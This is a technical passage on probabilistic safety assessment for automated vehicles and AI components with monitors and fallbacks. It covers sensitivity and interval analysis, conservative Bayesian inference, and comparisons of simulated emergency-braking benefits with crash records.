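Straub and colleagues also show that Sobol indices are enough when the loss grows with the square of the difference between the chosen design value and the value that turns out to be needed. In that case, the first-order index equals the relative value of information. Installing a safeguard is usually a yes-or-no choice, so the loss rarely takes this form.

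### A car model with parameters nobody can measure

Some inputs can't practically be measured before deployment. When Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled the safety of a self-driving car in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, they used recorded human driving to estimate how often cars have to brake for a hazard, on open road and at intersections. But they had no good data on how often a hazard becomes an accident, so they tried different values. If a parameter turned out to matter, they could look for the highest value at which the risk was still acceptable.

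They compared failures of perception, where the car overlooks a hazard for a moment, with failures of the "driving policy", which plans the response and, in their model, includes the safety monitor. With perfect planning and a 1-in-1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a driving policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%.

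Popov and colleagues varied several parameters together in a final set of ten experiments. The results fell into two groups, which differed tenfold in the failure rate of the driving policy, and they concluded that the other parameters had a negligible effect. This is hard to judge from these experiments, because the group with the worse driving policy also had the worst perception. However, a separate experiment supports their conclusion. It combined the same poor perception with a driving policy that failed only after late detections, and the probability of an accident was only around 0.01%.

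The conclusion also depends on a parameter that the final experiments held fixed, which ruled out accidents while the car was still overlooking a hazard. In an earlier set of experiments that allowed such accidents, making the driving policy ten times more reliable reduced the probability of a serious accident only threefold, from 1.8% to 0.6%. Perception therefore seems unimportant partly because brief lapses are harmless in the model, just as false alarms seem unimportant if the fallback is perfect. The researchers' advice to concentrate on the driving policy and its monitor may still be right, but a developer would need evidence about accidents during such lapses before relying on it.

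### BMW's safety framework

Werling and colleagues show how sensitivity analysis fits into the development of a real product. BMW used the framework they describe for Personal Pilot L3, an approved system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when asked.

Development starts with a list of hazard scenarios, traffic situations that could lead to harm if the car behaves wrongly. Their combined risk must stay within a budget based on human drivers. In the example, manual driving results in 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the automated system's rate must be lower by a chosen margin.

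Engineers accept the risk of some scenarios, such as a tree falling just in front of the car, because they are so rare. If a feature such as automatic lane change would need an impossibly reliable sensor system, they remove it. For the remaining scenarios, they add safeguards and predict the residual risk.

The main worked scenario is a partially blocked lane. The vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car suddenly has to brake for the stopped car. This happens about once in 50 hours of driving. The automated car has the same three voting sensors as in the earlier braking example.

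The engineers first look for the conditions that affect how far away a sensor detects the stopped car. This step is called factor screening. The document compares two ways of doing it for four factors: the stopped car's position, its angle, the automated car's speed and rain. Changing one factor at a time in 100 trials identified only position and speed. A factorial design, which tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, also showed that the angle matters and that its effect depends on speed. It used 96 trials and produced confidence intervals about a third narrower.

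The data in this comparison were artificial, so the true relationship is known:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here x₂ is the angle and x₃ is the speed, each −1 when low and +1 when high. In the one-at-a-time trials, the speed was low whenever the angle changed. At low speed the two terms with x₂ become −2x₂ + 2x₂ and cancel, so more of these trials would never have revealed the angle's effect. At high speed they add up to −4x₂, which makes the angle one of the strongest influences.

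Next, the engineers estimate how often each sensor misses the obstacle completely. They re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a test track and use the same estimate as in the braking example,

p̂ = (n_f + 1)/(n + 2)

where n_f is the number of failures in n trials. The formula is the mean of the Bayesian estimate if every failure probability between zero and one was equally likely before the test. It avoids an estimate of zero for a sensor that never failed, but the choice of starting distribution matters when failures are so few. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives (n_f + 0.5)/(n + 1). In the braking example, it would lower the predicted failure probability from about 1.1 to 0.6 in 100,000.

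A Bayesian network connects the conditions, the sensors' detection distances, errors in braking control, the collision speed and the injuries. Data from customers' cars provide the distribution of speeds and positions, and accident research provides the injury risk at each collision speed. A Monte Carlo simulation of 100,000 encounters gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a sampling error of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With one encounter every 50 hours, the probability is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The risk from this one scenario is about 7.5 times the risk from all the human driving in the example, and Werling and colleagues describe it as roughly an order of magnitude above the total budget.

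Scatter plots of the simulated encounters showed that the car's initial speed accounted for most of the risk, and that more accurate braking control would hardly reduce it. At higher speeds the sensors responded later and the car needed more distance to stop. The effect is strongly nonlinear. At the assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², a car that starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle stops in time from 50 km/h, but from 60 km/h it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

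A lower speed limit for the whole system would have reduced the risk, but customers could then have used it much less often. The engineers also rejected a shorter delay in the sensors' response, because the delay filters out false detections that would cause unnecessary braking. The fleet data showed that cars usually stopped between lanes because the neighbouring lane was congested, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic next to it. They had identified the problem through global sensitivity analysis, and they used local sensitivity analysis to choose a limit that stayed within the risk budget without making the system unavailable too often.

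Werling and colleagues also use sensitivity analysis to decide which cautious assumptions to replace with data. They keep an assumption if it barely affects the total predicted risk and investigate it if it contributes a lot. In their experience, the predicted risk falls steadily during development but sometimes rises when better data replace an early assumption. They advise weighting each sensitivity by the risk of its scenario, since a 10% reduction in the most dangerous scenario may prevent more harm than a 90% reduction in a harmless one.

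The example is good evidence that the method can lead engineers to a useful design change, but it can't show that the predictions are accurate. According to the document, its numbers sacrifice some realism for clarity, and it doesn't give the risk after the speed limit was added. The worked scenario also misprints the failure probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 failures in 1,000 trials as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. The formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, which are the values in an earlier example. Even with the correct values, if the sensors fail independently, cases in which two sensors miss the obstacle completely could account for at most about a fifth of the predicted injuries.

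The document's only statement about experience on the road is that all parameters are within the expected range, and it gives no data. This product is unlikely to provide much more field evidence. In March 2026, BMWBLOG reported that BMW was dropping the system from the updated 7 Series after about two years, because too few customers bought the €5,110 option for it to be profitable. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW still didn't offer it in November, although development was continuing. BMW withdrew the system for commercial reasons, which aren't evidence against the safety prediction, but the withdrawal makes the prediction harder to test. By the rule of three, it would take about 20 million hours of automated driving without a severe injury to show with 95% confidence that the system was at least as safe as the human drivers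 in the example.

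## What can be concluded when the numbers are known only as ranges?

Engineers may have to choose a design when they know most failure parameters only as ranges. Interval analysis computes the lowest and highest outputs those ranges allow, without assuming that some values in a range are more likely than others. The true output lies between these two results as long as each range contains the parameter's true value.

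### Interval analysis of the monitor and fallback

The predicted benefit of the monitor and fallback is

B = c(1 − f) − af(1 − p)/p

The ranges are the same as in the sensitivity analysis: 0.001–0.02 for the error probability p, 0.7–0.95 for the coverage c, 0.01–0.05 for the false-alarm rate a, and 0.01–0.1 for the fallback's failure probability f. Raising p or c always raises B, and raising a or f always lowers it, so the extremes lie at the ends of the ranges:

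B_min = 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 999 ≈ −4.4

B_max = 0.95 × 0.99 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 49 ≈ 0.94

When several inputs changed together, the safeguard could remove 94% of the original risk or make it more than five times as large. Changing one input at a time never increased the risk by more than 14%.

If the team can show that p is at least 0.01, the benefit lies between about 0.13 and 0.94, so the safeguard certainly helps. Showing that p is above 0.0079 would be enough to establish that the benefit is positive. If 10,000 random tests of the AI component produced 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for p would run from 0.0081 to 0.0122. Because that whole interval is above 0.0079, the team could conclude that the safeguard helps without better data on the monitor or the fallback.

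A computer can also do interval analysis one operation at a time, adding and multiplying ranges instead of numbers. This can make the result too wide when a variable appears more than once. For example, p/p is always 1, but dividing the range 0.001–0.02 by itself gives 0.05 to 20, because the two copies of p can take different values in the calculation. The original form of the benefit, B = 1 − H/p, has this problem, since p also appears in the residual risk H. Calculating it step by step gives −11.9 to 0.99 instead of −4.4 to 0.94.

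The rewritten formula avoids the problem if (1 − p)/p is written as 1/p − 1, so that p appears only once. The formula still contains f twice, but this doesn't matter because a higher f lowers the benefit in both places. When rewriting is impractical, analysts can check every combination of end points, provided that increasing any one input either always raises the output or always lowers it. Four inputs have 16 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. If increasing an input can raise the output in one part of its range and lower it in another, the output's highest or lowest value may occur between the end points, and the computer has to search for it or divide the range into small pieces.

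### Is a range enough for a decision?

Replacing each range with a probability distribution, as many analysts would, makes the results depend on which distributions are chosen. As the sensitivity analysis showed, independent uniform distributions give a mean benefit of about 0.52. Making p log-uniform, so that each doubling of p is equally likely, lowers the mean to about 0.26. It also raises the chance that the safeguard does harm from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 5. Both sets of distributions fit the same ranges, and neither is based on data.

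A Bayesian can reply that the team has to either install the monitor or leave it out, and that a range of −4.4 to 0.94 supports neither choice. Under the usual axioms of rational choice, a consistent decision-maker acts as if they had a single distribution, and stating that distribution openly is better than leaving it implicit. The worst case also needs four unfavourable values at once, which engineers may have good reason to think unlikely. In the example, the uniform and log-uniform distributions both favour installing the monitor, so the choice between them doesn't affect the decision. With the log-uniform distribution, the monitor still reduces the expected failures from about 6,300 to 3,000 per million demands.

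Defenders of imprecise probability would keep every distribution that fits the evidence and report the lowest and highest expected values. If the same option is best under every distribution, the team can choose it. If the best option varies, using a single distribution would hide that the decision depends on a guess. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make a practical version of this argument in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They write that a complete distribution adds assumptions the assessor can't justify, and that these can seriously affect the conclusion when tests produce few or no failures.

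Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor assumes a uniform distribution for the failure probability, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this distribution gives to three ranges: below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and higher. With the least favourable distribution that fits those probabilities, the program needs 46,861 demands without a failure, so assuming the exact shape of the uniform distribution had reduced the required testing by about 42,000 demands.

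A team can also decide without a single distribution. The maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst case. In the example, the worst case is 20,000 failures per million demands without the monitor and about 12,300 with it, so a team using this rule would install it. Another rule minimises the greatest possible regret. It also leads to installation, because the monitor could cause at most about 4,400 extra failures per million, while leaving it out could allow up to 18,700 that it would have prevented. But a regulator who insists that a safeguard must never add risk would use the same numbers to reject the monitor. A single distribution seems reasonable for the team's own choice, but the team would have to justify the distribution's shape to convince the regulator.

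### Probability boxes and nested simulation

The number of failures in the next 100 demands is uncertain both because it varies by chance and because the team doesn't know the failure probability. A probability box, or p-box, represents these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its two curves give the lowest and highest probability that a quantity is below each possible value. More data can narrow the gap between the curves, but it can't remove the chance variation that each curve describes.

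In the example, the residual risk H lies between 0.00016 and 0.0123, so the probability of at least one failure in 100 demands is between 1.6% and 71%. An analyst who averaged over the uniform distributions would report about 31%, and a reader could not tell from that figure how much of the uncertainty further tests might remove.

For a model without a simple formula, analysts can use nested Monte Carlo simulation. The outer loop picks a possible value for each unknown parameter. The inner loop simulates the chance events many times with those values, which gives one distribution of outcomes. After many passes through the outer loop, the lowest and highest distribution curves approximate the bounds of the p-box. With 1,000 outer passes and 10,000 inner runs in each, the simulation takes ten million runs.

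Random picks in the outer loop can easily miss the extremes. In the example, a uniformly random choice of the four parameters gives a benefit below −4 only about twice in a million, so 1,000 passes would almost certainly miss such values. Using the end points of the ranges or an optimisation method in the outer loop gives more reliable bounds.

### Markov models with intervals

Analysts can also put ranges into a Markov chain. Take the assistant from the earlier example, with its planner, lookup and writer. Let q be the probability that the planner requests a lookup and L the reliability of the lookup. The system's reliability is

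R = 0.98 × 0.99(1 − q)/(1 − 0.99qL)

If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and L between 0.90 and 0.99, then between 4.3% and 16.6% of requests fail. Parametric model checking derives such formulas automatically for larger models, and analysts can then insert ranges or look for break-even values. An interval Markov chain instead stores a range for each transition, and an algorithm picks the worst allowed probabilities in each state. These probabilities must still add up to one, so the algorithm can't make both of the planner's options unlikely.

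*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The researchers counted how often its neural network, TaxiNet, mistook one position or heading for another in 11,108 images, and used the counts in a Markov model. They also modelled a monitor that accepted 82% of the images and requested a new one when it rejected an image. The monitor lowered the predicted probability of leaving the taxiway and narrowed the confidence intervals. The calculation covered 30 time steps in less than 0.1 seconds with single estimates, but with intervals it couldn't get past four steps in two hours.

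The interval calculation also left out any type of misclassification that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never placed the aircraft to the right of the centre line in 398 images taken far to the left of it. By the rule of three, this error could still occur on up to 0.75% of such images, so the intervals may be too narrow in a way that matters for safety.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, could compare their predicted range for the crash probability with an observed result. They modelled a simulated car that brakes when the neural network YOLO11 detects an obstacle. They sorted 181,000 images from 500 approaches into distance bands and calculated a confidence interval for the detection probability in each band. They then widened the intervals, because the probability also changes within a band. The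 car crashed in 330 of 500 runs of the complete braking system, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62–70% for the crash probability. The model's range contained this interval for every band width they tried. A model with single estimates never contained the true value, and intervals without the widening contained it only when the bands were narrow.

This is good evidence that intervals can prevent false precision, but it comes from a system that crashes most of the time, not one that rarely fails. The intervals are also calculated as if the images were independent. Successive images from one approach look much alike, so the 181,000 images contain less information than the same number of independent images would.

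Ranges can be so wide that engineers learn little from them. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target and a model that divides the vehicle's surroundings into squares. In one comparison, halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998 for the same vehicle. A poor guarantee can therefore come from a coarse model as well as from a dangerous system.

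Guarantees also become weak when they assume the worst case at every step. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested a safeguard for TaxiNet that blocks any action unless it is safe with at least 95% probability for every error rate in the intervals. This guarantees only about a 36% probability of safety over 20 steps (0.95²⁰). In simulations, 66% of runs avoided failure when the error rates were random values from the intervals, and 73% did when Scarbro and Mangal chose unfavourable values. But the safeguard blocked every action, leaving the aircraft stuck, in 26.5% of the runs with random values and 34.5% of those with unfavourable ones.

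A predicted range is not guaranteed to hold in conditions outside the data it was based on. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) reports a predicted success probability of 0.58 to 1.00 for the vehicle, which then always succeeded in the same environment. When the researchers added a constant error to its estimates of the target's position, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, depending on the size of the error. Their statistical check on new data correctly rejected the model in all ten altered environments. However, they had left out smaller errors, for which they couldn't tell whether the model still applied.

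### When the dependence between failures is unknown

So far, the ranges concerned single probabilities. A team may also know how often each of two layers fails but not how often they fail together. The Fréchet bounds give the possible range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper bound applies if the more reliable layer fails only when the other one does too. If one layer fails once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 100, both could fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands. The more reliable layer has that same failure rate on its own, so a team that relies on the upper bound can't claim any benefit from adding the less reliable one.

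In the monitor example with p = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm on 2.88% of demands and the fallback would fail on 5% of all demands. If these two events are independent, they coincide on 0.144% of demands. If the team knows each individual probability exactly but nothing about how the events depend on each other, the two could coincide on anywhere from 0 to 2.88% of demands, and the predicted benefit could be anywhere from −198% to 90%.

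If there is evidence that the same inputs are difficult for both parts, it is reasonable to assume that their failures coincide at least as often as they would if they were independent. This assumption lowers the best case from 90% to about 76% but leaves the worst case unchanged. Improving the worst case requires direct evidence, such as tests of the second layer on inputs where the first has failed. In the example with two layers, if the second handles a random sample of 30 such inputs without failing, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that both layers fail together on at most one demand in 10,000, instead of one in 1,000.

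A related bound applies to confidence intervals. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If a team has separate 95% confidence intervals for four parameters, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value may therefore be as high as 20%. To have 95% confidence in all four together, the team needs 98.75% intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues corrected the intervals for their distance bands this way. Scarbro and Mangal point out that analysts could use narrower intervals if they could justify assuming independence.

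### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers often have some belief about a system's reliability before testing it, but cannot specify a complete probability distribution. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method finds the prior distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable conclusion once the test results are included.

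Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence w that the death rate per mile is at most ε, and the cars then drive n miles without a death. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is below a less demanding limit b. The least favourable distribution puts the probability w exactly at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above b, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence in the claim is then at least

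w(1 − ε)ⁿ / [w(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues took b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the rate for human drivers in the United States, and set ε a hundred times lower. If w is 0.9, the confidence reaches 95% when

n = ln(19/9)/(b − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

The classical method used in *Driving to Safety* needs 275 million miles. The conservative method needs 476 million if w is only 0.1, and about the same distance as the classical method if w is close to 0.5. However, 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong belief to hold before any road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from verifying a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning. Dong and colleagues intend their reliability estimates for classifiers to supply such prior beliefs too.

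Claiming a death rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile with w = 0.9 would take about 186 million miles of driving without a death, but 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After a death, the least favourable distribution moves the probability w to that value, because a car that safe would almost never kill anyone and the death is therefore strong evidence against such a low rate. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹² instead, about 2.2 billion miles would be enough. The choice of lowest rate hardly matters when there have been no deaths.

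An assessor can also use the method to apply evidence from an old version of the software to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million further miles without a death to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the goal of a hundredfold improvement.

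The least favourable distribution depends on the claim. It has a high failure rate if the claim is that a car is safe, but a low error rate in the monitored component if the claim is that a monitor reduces risk. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a distribution from one question for another may give results that are too optimistic. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative inference to set the transition probabilities of Markov models, so the analyst has to decide in advance which result should be conservative.

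### Dominance and break-even values

One design dominates another if it is better for every combination of values that the ranges allow. This can be clear even when the benefit of each design is very uncertain. Suppose a second design uses the same AI component and monitor as the first, but its fallback fails half as often. Interval analysis puts its benefit between −1.8 and 0.94, which lies almost entirely within the first design's range of −4.4 to 0.94. But subtracting one formula from the other gives

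B₂ − B₁ = (f/2)[c + a(1 − p)/p]

This difference lies between 0.006 and 2.5, so the second design is better whatever the true values are. An analyst who subtracted one design's range from the other's would get −2.8 to 5.3 and miss this, because that calculation allows the shared parameters to take different values in each design.

Where neither design dominates, a break-even value shows what the choice depends on. The monitor and fallback start to help when p exceeds

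p* = af/[af + c(1 − f)]

With the original values, the safeguard breaks even when p is about 0.0012. Over the full ranges of a, c and f, the break-even value lies between 0.0001 and 0.0079. The safeguard helps if p is above 0.0079 and does harm if p is below 0.0001, wherever a, c and f fall in their ranges. If p is between those two limits, the team needs to know more about the monitor and the fallback to tell whether the safeguard helps.

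The same approach works for choosing between two monitors. In the earlier comparison, the monitor with higher coverage was better than the one with fewer false alarms when p was above about 0.004, assuming a fallback that fails 5% of the time. If the team knows only that the fallback fails between 1% and 10% of the time, the break-even value of p lies between 0.0008 and 0.0083. A team that expects p to be around 0.01 can therefore choose the monitor with higher coverage without testing the fallback further.

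Engineers can also turn a break-even value into a design requirement. If the false-alarm rate is at most 0.63%, the benefit is positive for all values of p, c and f in their ranges. Adjusting a monitor to raise fewer false alarms usually also lowers its coverage. The calculation already assumes the lowest coverage in the range, so the requirement is sufficient as long as the monitor still catches at least 70% of errors.

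## Have simulated predictions for vehicle safety systems matched crash records?

Road vehicles are the best place to compare a predicted benefit with what happened later. Researchers simulate a new safety system on recorded crashes before many cars have it, and police and insurers count crashes for years after it goes on sale. Scheerer had no such outside check for the steering networks, so the main test was whether the results were plausible. Vehicle safety systems also resemble the monitor and fallback in the earlier example. An automatic emergency brake detects an imminent collision and takes over from the driver, so it can miss a danger, brake for no reason or brake too late.

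### From a recorded crash to a predicted benefit

Alvarez, Page and colleagues, in *Prospective Effectiveness Assessment of ADAS and Active Safety Systems via Virtual Simulation*, reviewed how European car makers and research institutes predict the benefit of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Analysts select the crashes that the system could affect, such as all collisions between cars and cyclists in a crash database. They reconstruct the last few seconds before each impact, and these reconstructions usually serve as the baseline. They then simulate each crash with the system installed. If the collision still happens, they estimate the harm with an injury risk function, which gives the probability of injury at each impact speed. They may then scale the result to a fleet or country.

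For example, a car might be driving at 60 km/h towards a cyclist who is crossing the road. Its emergency brake triggers one second before the car would hit the cyclist without braking. The car starts to slow down 0.2 seconds later, reaches a deceleration of 0.9 g after another 0.36 seconds, and hits the cyclist at about 35 km/h. If the risk of serious injury is 40% at 60 km/h and 10% at 35 km/h, the system's benefit in crashes of this kind is zero when measured by crashes prevented and 75% when measured by serious injuries prevented. The 75% also depends on the curve relating impact speed to injury risk, and Alvarez and colleagues point out that such curves reflect the particular casualties in the sample used to derive them.

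Scaling simulated results up to a whole region adds assumptions that have nothing to do with the simulation. The European research project PROSPECT, which developed systems to protect pedestrians and cyclists, forecast that they would save 79 to 95 lives in the EU in 2025 and 280 to 336 in 2030. It assumed that the share of cars with the systems would grow from 5.8% to 20%, and user acceptance from 84.5% to 87%. Multiplied together, the two shares rise from 4.9% to 17.4%, a factor of about 3.5. The forecast number of lives saved grows by the same factor, so the whole increase comes from the assumed uptake. If sales turn out lower, the forecast will be wrong even if the simulation was right. A fair test of the simulation would therefore compare the predicted and actual benefit per equipped car.

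*Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) describes three kinds of baseline that analysts can choose from: real events as they happened, altered versions of real events, and artificial events based on statistical distributions. ISO/TS 21934-2, a 2024 standard titled *Prospective safety performance assessment of pre-crash technology by virtual simulation*, has guidelines for all three. Analysts have to document where their data came from and how well the data represent the traffic in question. They should validate the simulation with data they didn't use to build it, or explain why the same data are good enough. The standard gives no method for scaling up the results.

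ISO defines a trustworthy simulation result as one that agrees with the system's safety performance in the real world. Nobody knows this performance before the system goes on sale, so until then developers can validate only parts of the simulation, such as the brake model. In *Requirements and Data Sources Needed for Validation of Component Properties and Performance*, Ljung Aust, Gordon and colleagues describe how Volvo, Ford and the University of Michigan did this for three systems that address lane departures. The team checked its models of the driver, the car, the road and the technology against crash records, recordings of everyday driving and track tests. One of the systems warns tired drivers, but the team knew least about fatigue, because crash reports miss many cases and there was no feasible alternative source.

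### Eight teams simulate the same brake

P.E.A.R.S., the group behind Alvarez and colleagues' review, also tested whether different teams would arrive at the same prediction. In a round-robin published in 2019, eight partners simulated the same emergency brake with their own software. They all received the same description of the sensor, the delays and the braking force, and the same four situations in which a car hits a cyclist. Each team varied the car's speed from 20 to 60 km/h and used three settings for the sensor's field of view, which made 102 simulations. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the teams.

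| Sensor's field of view | Collisions avoided | Average reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 48° | 15–56% | 7.9–17.8 km/h |
| 60° | 24–65% | 12.4–25.8 km/h |
| 90° | 44–74% | 19.7–26.4 km/h |

The predictions depended about as much on the team as on the sensor. One team predicted that the brake with the narrowest field of view would avoid 56% of the collisions, while another predicted only 44% for the widest. A car maker that compared the first team's estimate for the narrow sensor with the second team's estimate for the wide one would choose the worse sensor. Comparing both sensors with the same software avoids this problem.

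The differences arose partly because the instructions did not specify how to calculate the time to collision, which was supposed to trigger the brake when it fell below one second. Some teams used the distance to the point where the car would hit the bicycle, and others used the distance to the nearest part of the cyclist. In one situation, these methods would trigger the brake between 0.99 and 1.08 seconds before the impact. The teams' models of the car also braked differently, and the exact point of impact varied by a few centimetres. With the narrower sensors, the teams disagreed more often about whether the car had detected the cyclist.

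These seemingly minor details can change the result considerably. In the example above, braking a tenth of a second earlier lowers the impact speed from 35 to 29 km/h. The details matter even more near the speed at which the car can only just stop. If one treats the cyclist as a fixed obstacle, a car that starts at 40 km/h needs about five centimetres more road to stop than it has, so a slightly different model turns the collision into an avoided one. In two situations that P.E.A.R.S. examined closely, the teams' impact speeds differed by only 3.5 and 5.6 km/h, much less than one might expect from the spread in avoided collisions.

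The round-robin measured how closely the teams' results agreed, but not how accurate they were, because there were no real crashes to compare them with. Real predictions probably differ more from each other, since teams usually also choose their own baseline crashes and injury curves.

### Which crashes go into the simulation?

The share of crashes that a braking system prevents depends on which crashes are counted. Suppose it prevents 80% of mild rear-end crashes and 20% of severe ones. If three quarters of all rear-end crashes are mild, it prevents 65% overall. A simulation based on a database of only severe crashes will predict 20%, which is correct for those crashes but too low for rear-end crashes as a whole.

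Detailed crash databases leave out most mild crashes. Wu (2026), in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, explains that the German database GIDAS covers crashes in which someone was injured, and the American database CISS covers crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Simulated crashes tend to have the opposite bias. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) notes that simulated traffic typically produces few severe crashes, so the predicted benefit of a safety system mostly reflects mild ones.

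In *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022) of Chalmers University of Technology turned ordinary driving into crashes by simulating a following driver who never reacts, as if asleep. They used drone recordings of German motorways and recordings of near-crashes in American cars, and compared the results with reconstructed crashes on German motorways. The two cars' initial speeds differed by no more than 10 km/h in 89% of the simulated crashes based on everyday driving and 75% of those based on near-crashes, but in only 13% of the real crashes, many of which involved a car catching up with a much slower or stationary one. The simulated crashes therefore had much lower impact speeds, both with and without an emergency brake.

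Olleja and colleagues also compared two brake designs. One brakes as soon as braking is about to become too late, and the other waits until the driver can no longer steer away comfortably. The second design is meant to reduce unnecessary braking, but it avoided fewer crashes in all three data sets, even though the severity of the crashes differed between them. Waiting also reduced unnecessary braking only slightly. In the 131 near-crashes, which the drivers avoided themselves, the first design triggered 28 times and the second about 25 times.

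Simulated crashes can also differ from recorded ones because the records leave out minor crashes. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, took 103 rear-end crashes from GIDAS and replaced the following driver's reaction with a model. The model's drivers look away from the road, follow too closely, brake too gently or don't react at all. The simulations produced many minor crashes, which GIDAS would never have recorded. An earlier estimate was that 70–75% of rear-end crashes only damage property. The researchers therefore removed simulated crashes to imitate GIDAS's selection. Their results indicate that this correction makes the comparison considerably more accurate, although the simulated crashes were still somewhat too mild.

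Wu compared 866 crashes from GIDAS with 5,000 scenarios meant to represent rear-end crashes of every severity, using four measures and deciding beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable on each. Only one measure, the hardest braking by the car in front, passed. An ordinary significance test found no difference in that car's change in speed on impact, but this is weak evidence of similarity, and Wu could not show from the data that the two sets were similar enough on that measure.

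Newer AI methods have reduced this problem but not solved it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a program that uses records of real crashes to generate simulated ones. The share of emergency responses was 12% in crashes generated without the records, 22% in those generated with them, and 32% in real crashes.

### Automatic emergency braking

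*Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) lists a simulated prediction and a later field estimate for emergency braking. In 2012, Kusano and Gabler simulated systems that warn the driver and brake if necessary. They predicted that these systems would prevent few rear-end crashes but would reduce the number of belted drivers with moderate or worse injuries by 29% to 50%. In 2017, Cicchino found that cars with only a warning were involved in 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and cars that also had automatic braking were involved in 50% fewer.

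The 29–50% range is for injured drivers and the 27–50% range is for crashes, so their similarity doesn't show that the prediction was accurate. The predicted reduction in the number of crashes was much too low. A likely reason is the selection of crashes. Kusano and Gabler used data recorders from cars that had crashed, and databases with that much detail mostly contain serious crashes, in which the brake can reduce the speed but rarely stop the car in time. Crash statistics also include many low-speed crashes that the brake can prevent completely. The systems on sale by 2017 may also have been better than the simulated ones.

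Another prediction is closer to the crash data, but the two are hard to compare for the same reason. A simulation of 104 reconstructed crashes, weighted to match the crash pattern in New South Wales, predicted that emergency braking would reduce fatal crashes by 20–25% and injury crashes by 25–35%. A later analysis of crash records from several countries found that cars with low-speed emergency braking had 38% fewer rear-end crashes, the only type it counted. A system can prevent 38% of rear-end crashes but a much smaller share of all injury crashes.

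Field estimates also have weaknesses. Crash records don't show how far each car drove, so analysts often use "induced exposure", which estimates the amount of driving from crashes that the system can't affect. For emergency braking, they can compare how often a car runs into the one in front with how often another car runs into it from behind. Suppose a group of cars without the system has 100 crashes of each kind, and a similar group with the system has 62 front crashes and 100 rear ones. The estimated reduction is 38%. But cars that brake suddenly may also get hit from behind more often. If this raised the number of rear crashes to 110, the estimated reduction would increase to 44%, although the system had caused ten extra crashes.

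The estimates can also be very uncertain. The Monash University Accident Research Centre used Australian crash data to estimate the value of the injuries that emergency braking could prevent. The result was 1,513 million dollars, with an interval from 186 million to 2,569 million, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any prediction of a positive benefit.

### Stability control and anti-lock brakes

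Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. It went on sale in 1995 and has some of the strongest field evidence of any vehicle safety system. However, it is a poor test of simulation because the estimates that persuaded regulators to require it came mainly from comparing the crash records of cars with and without it.

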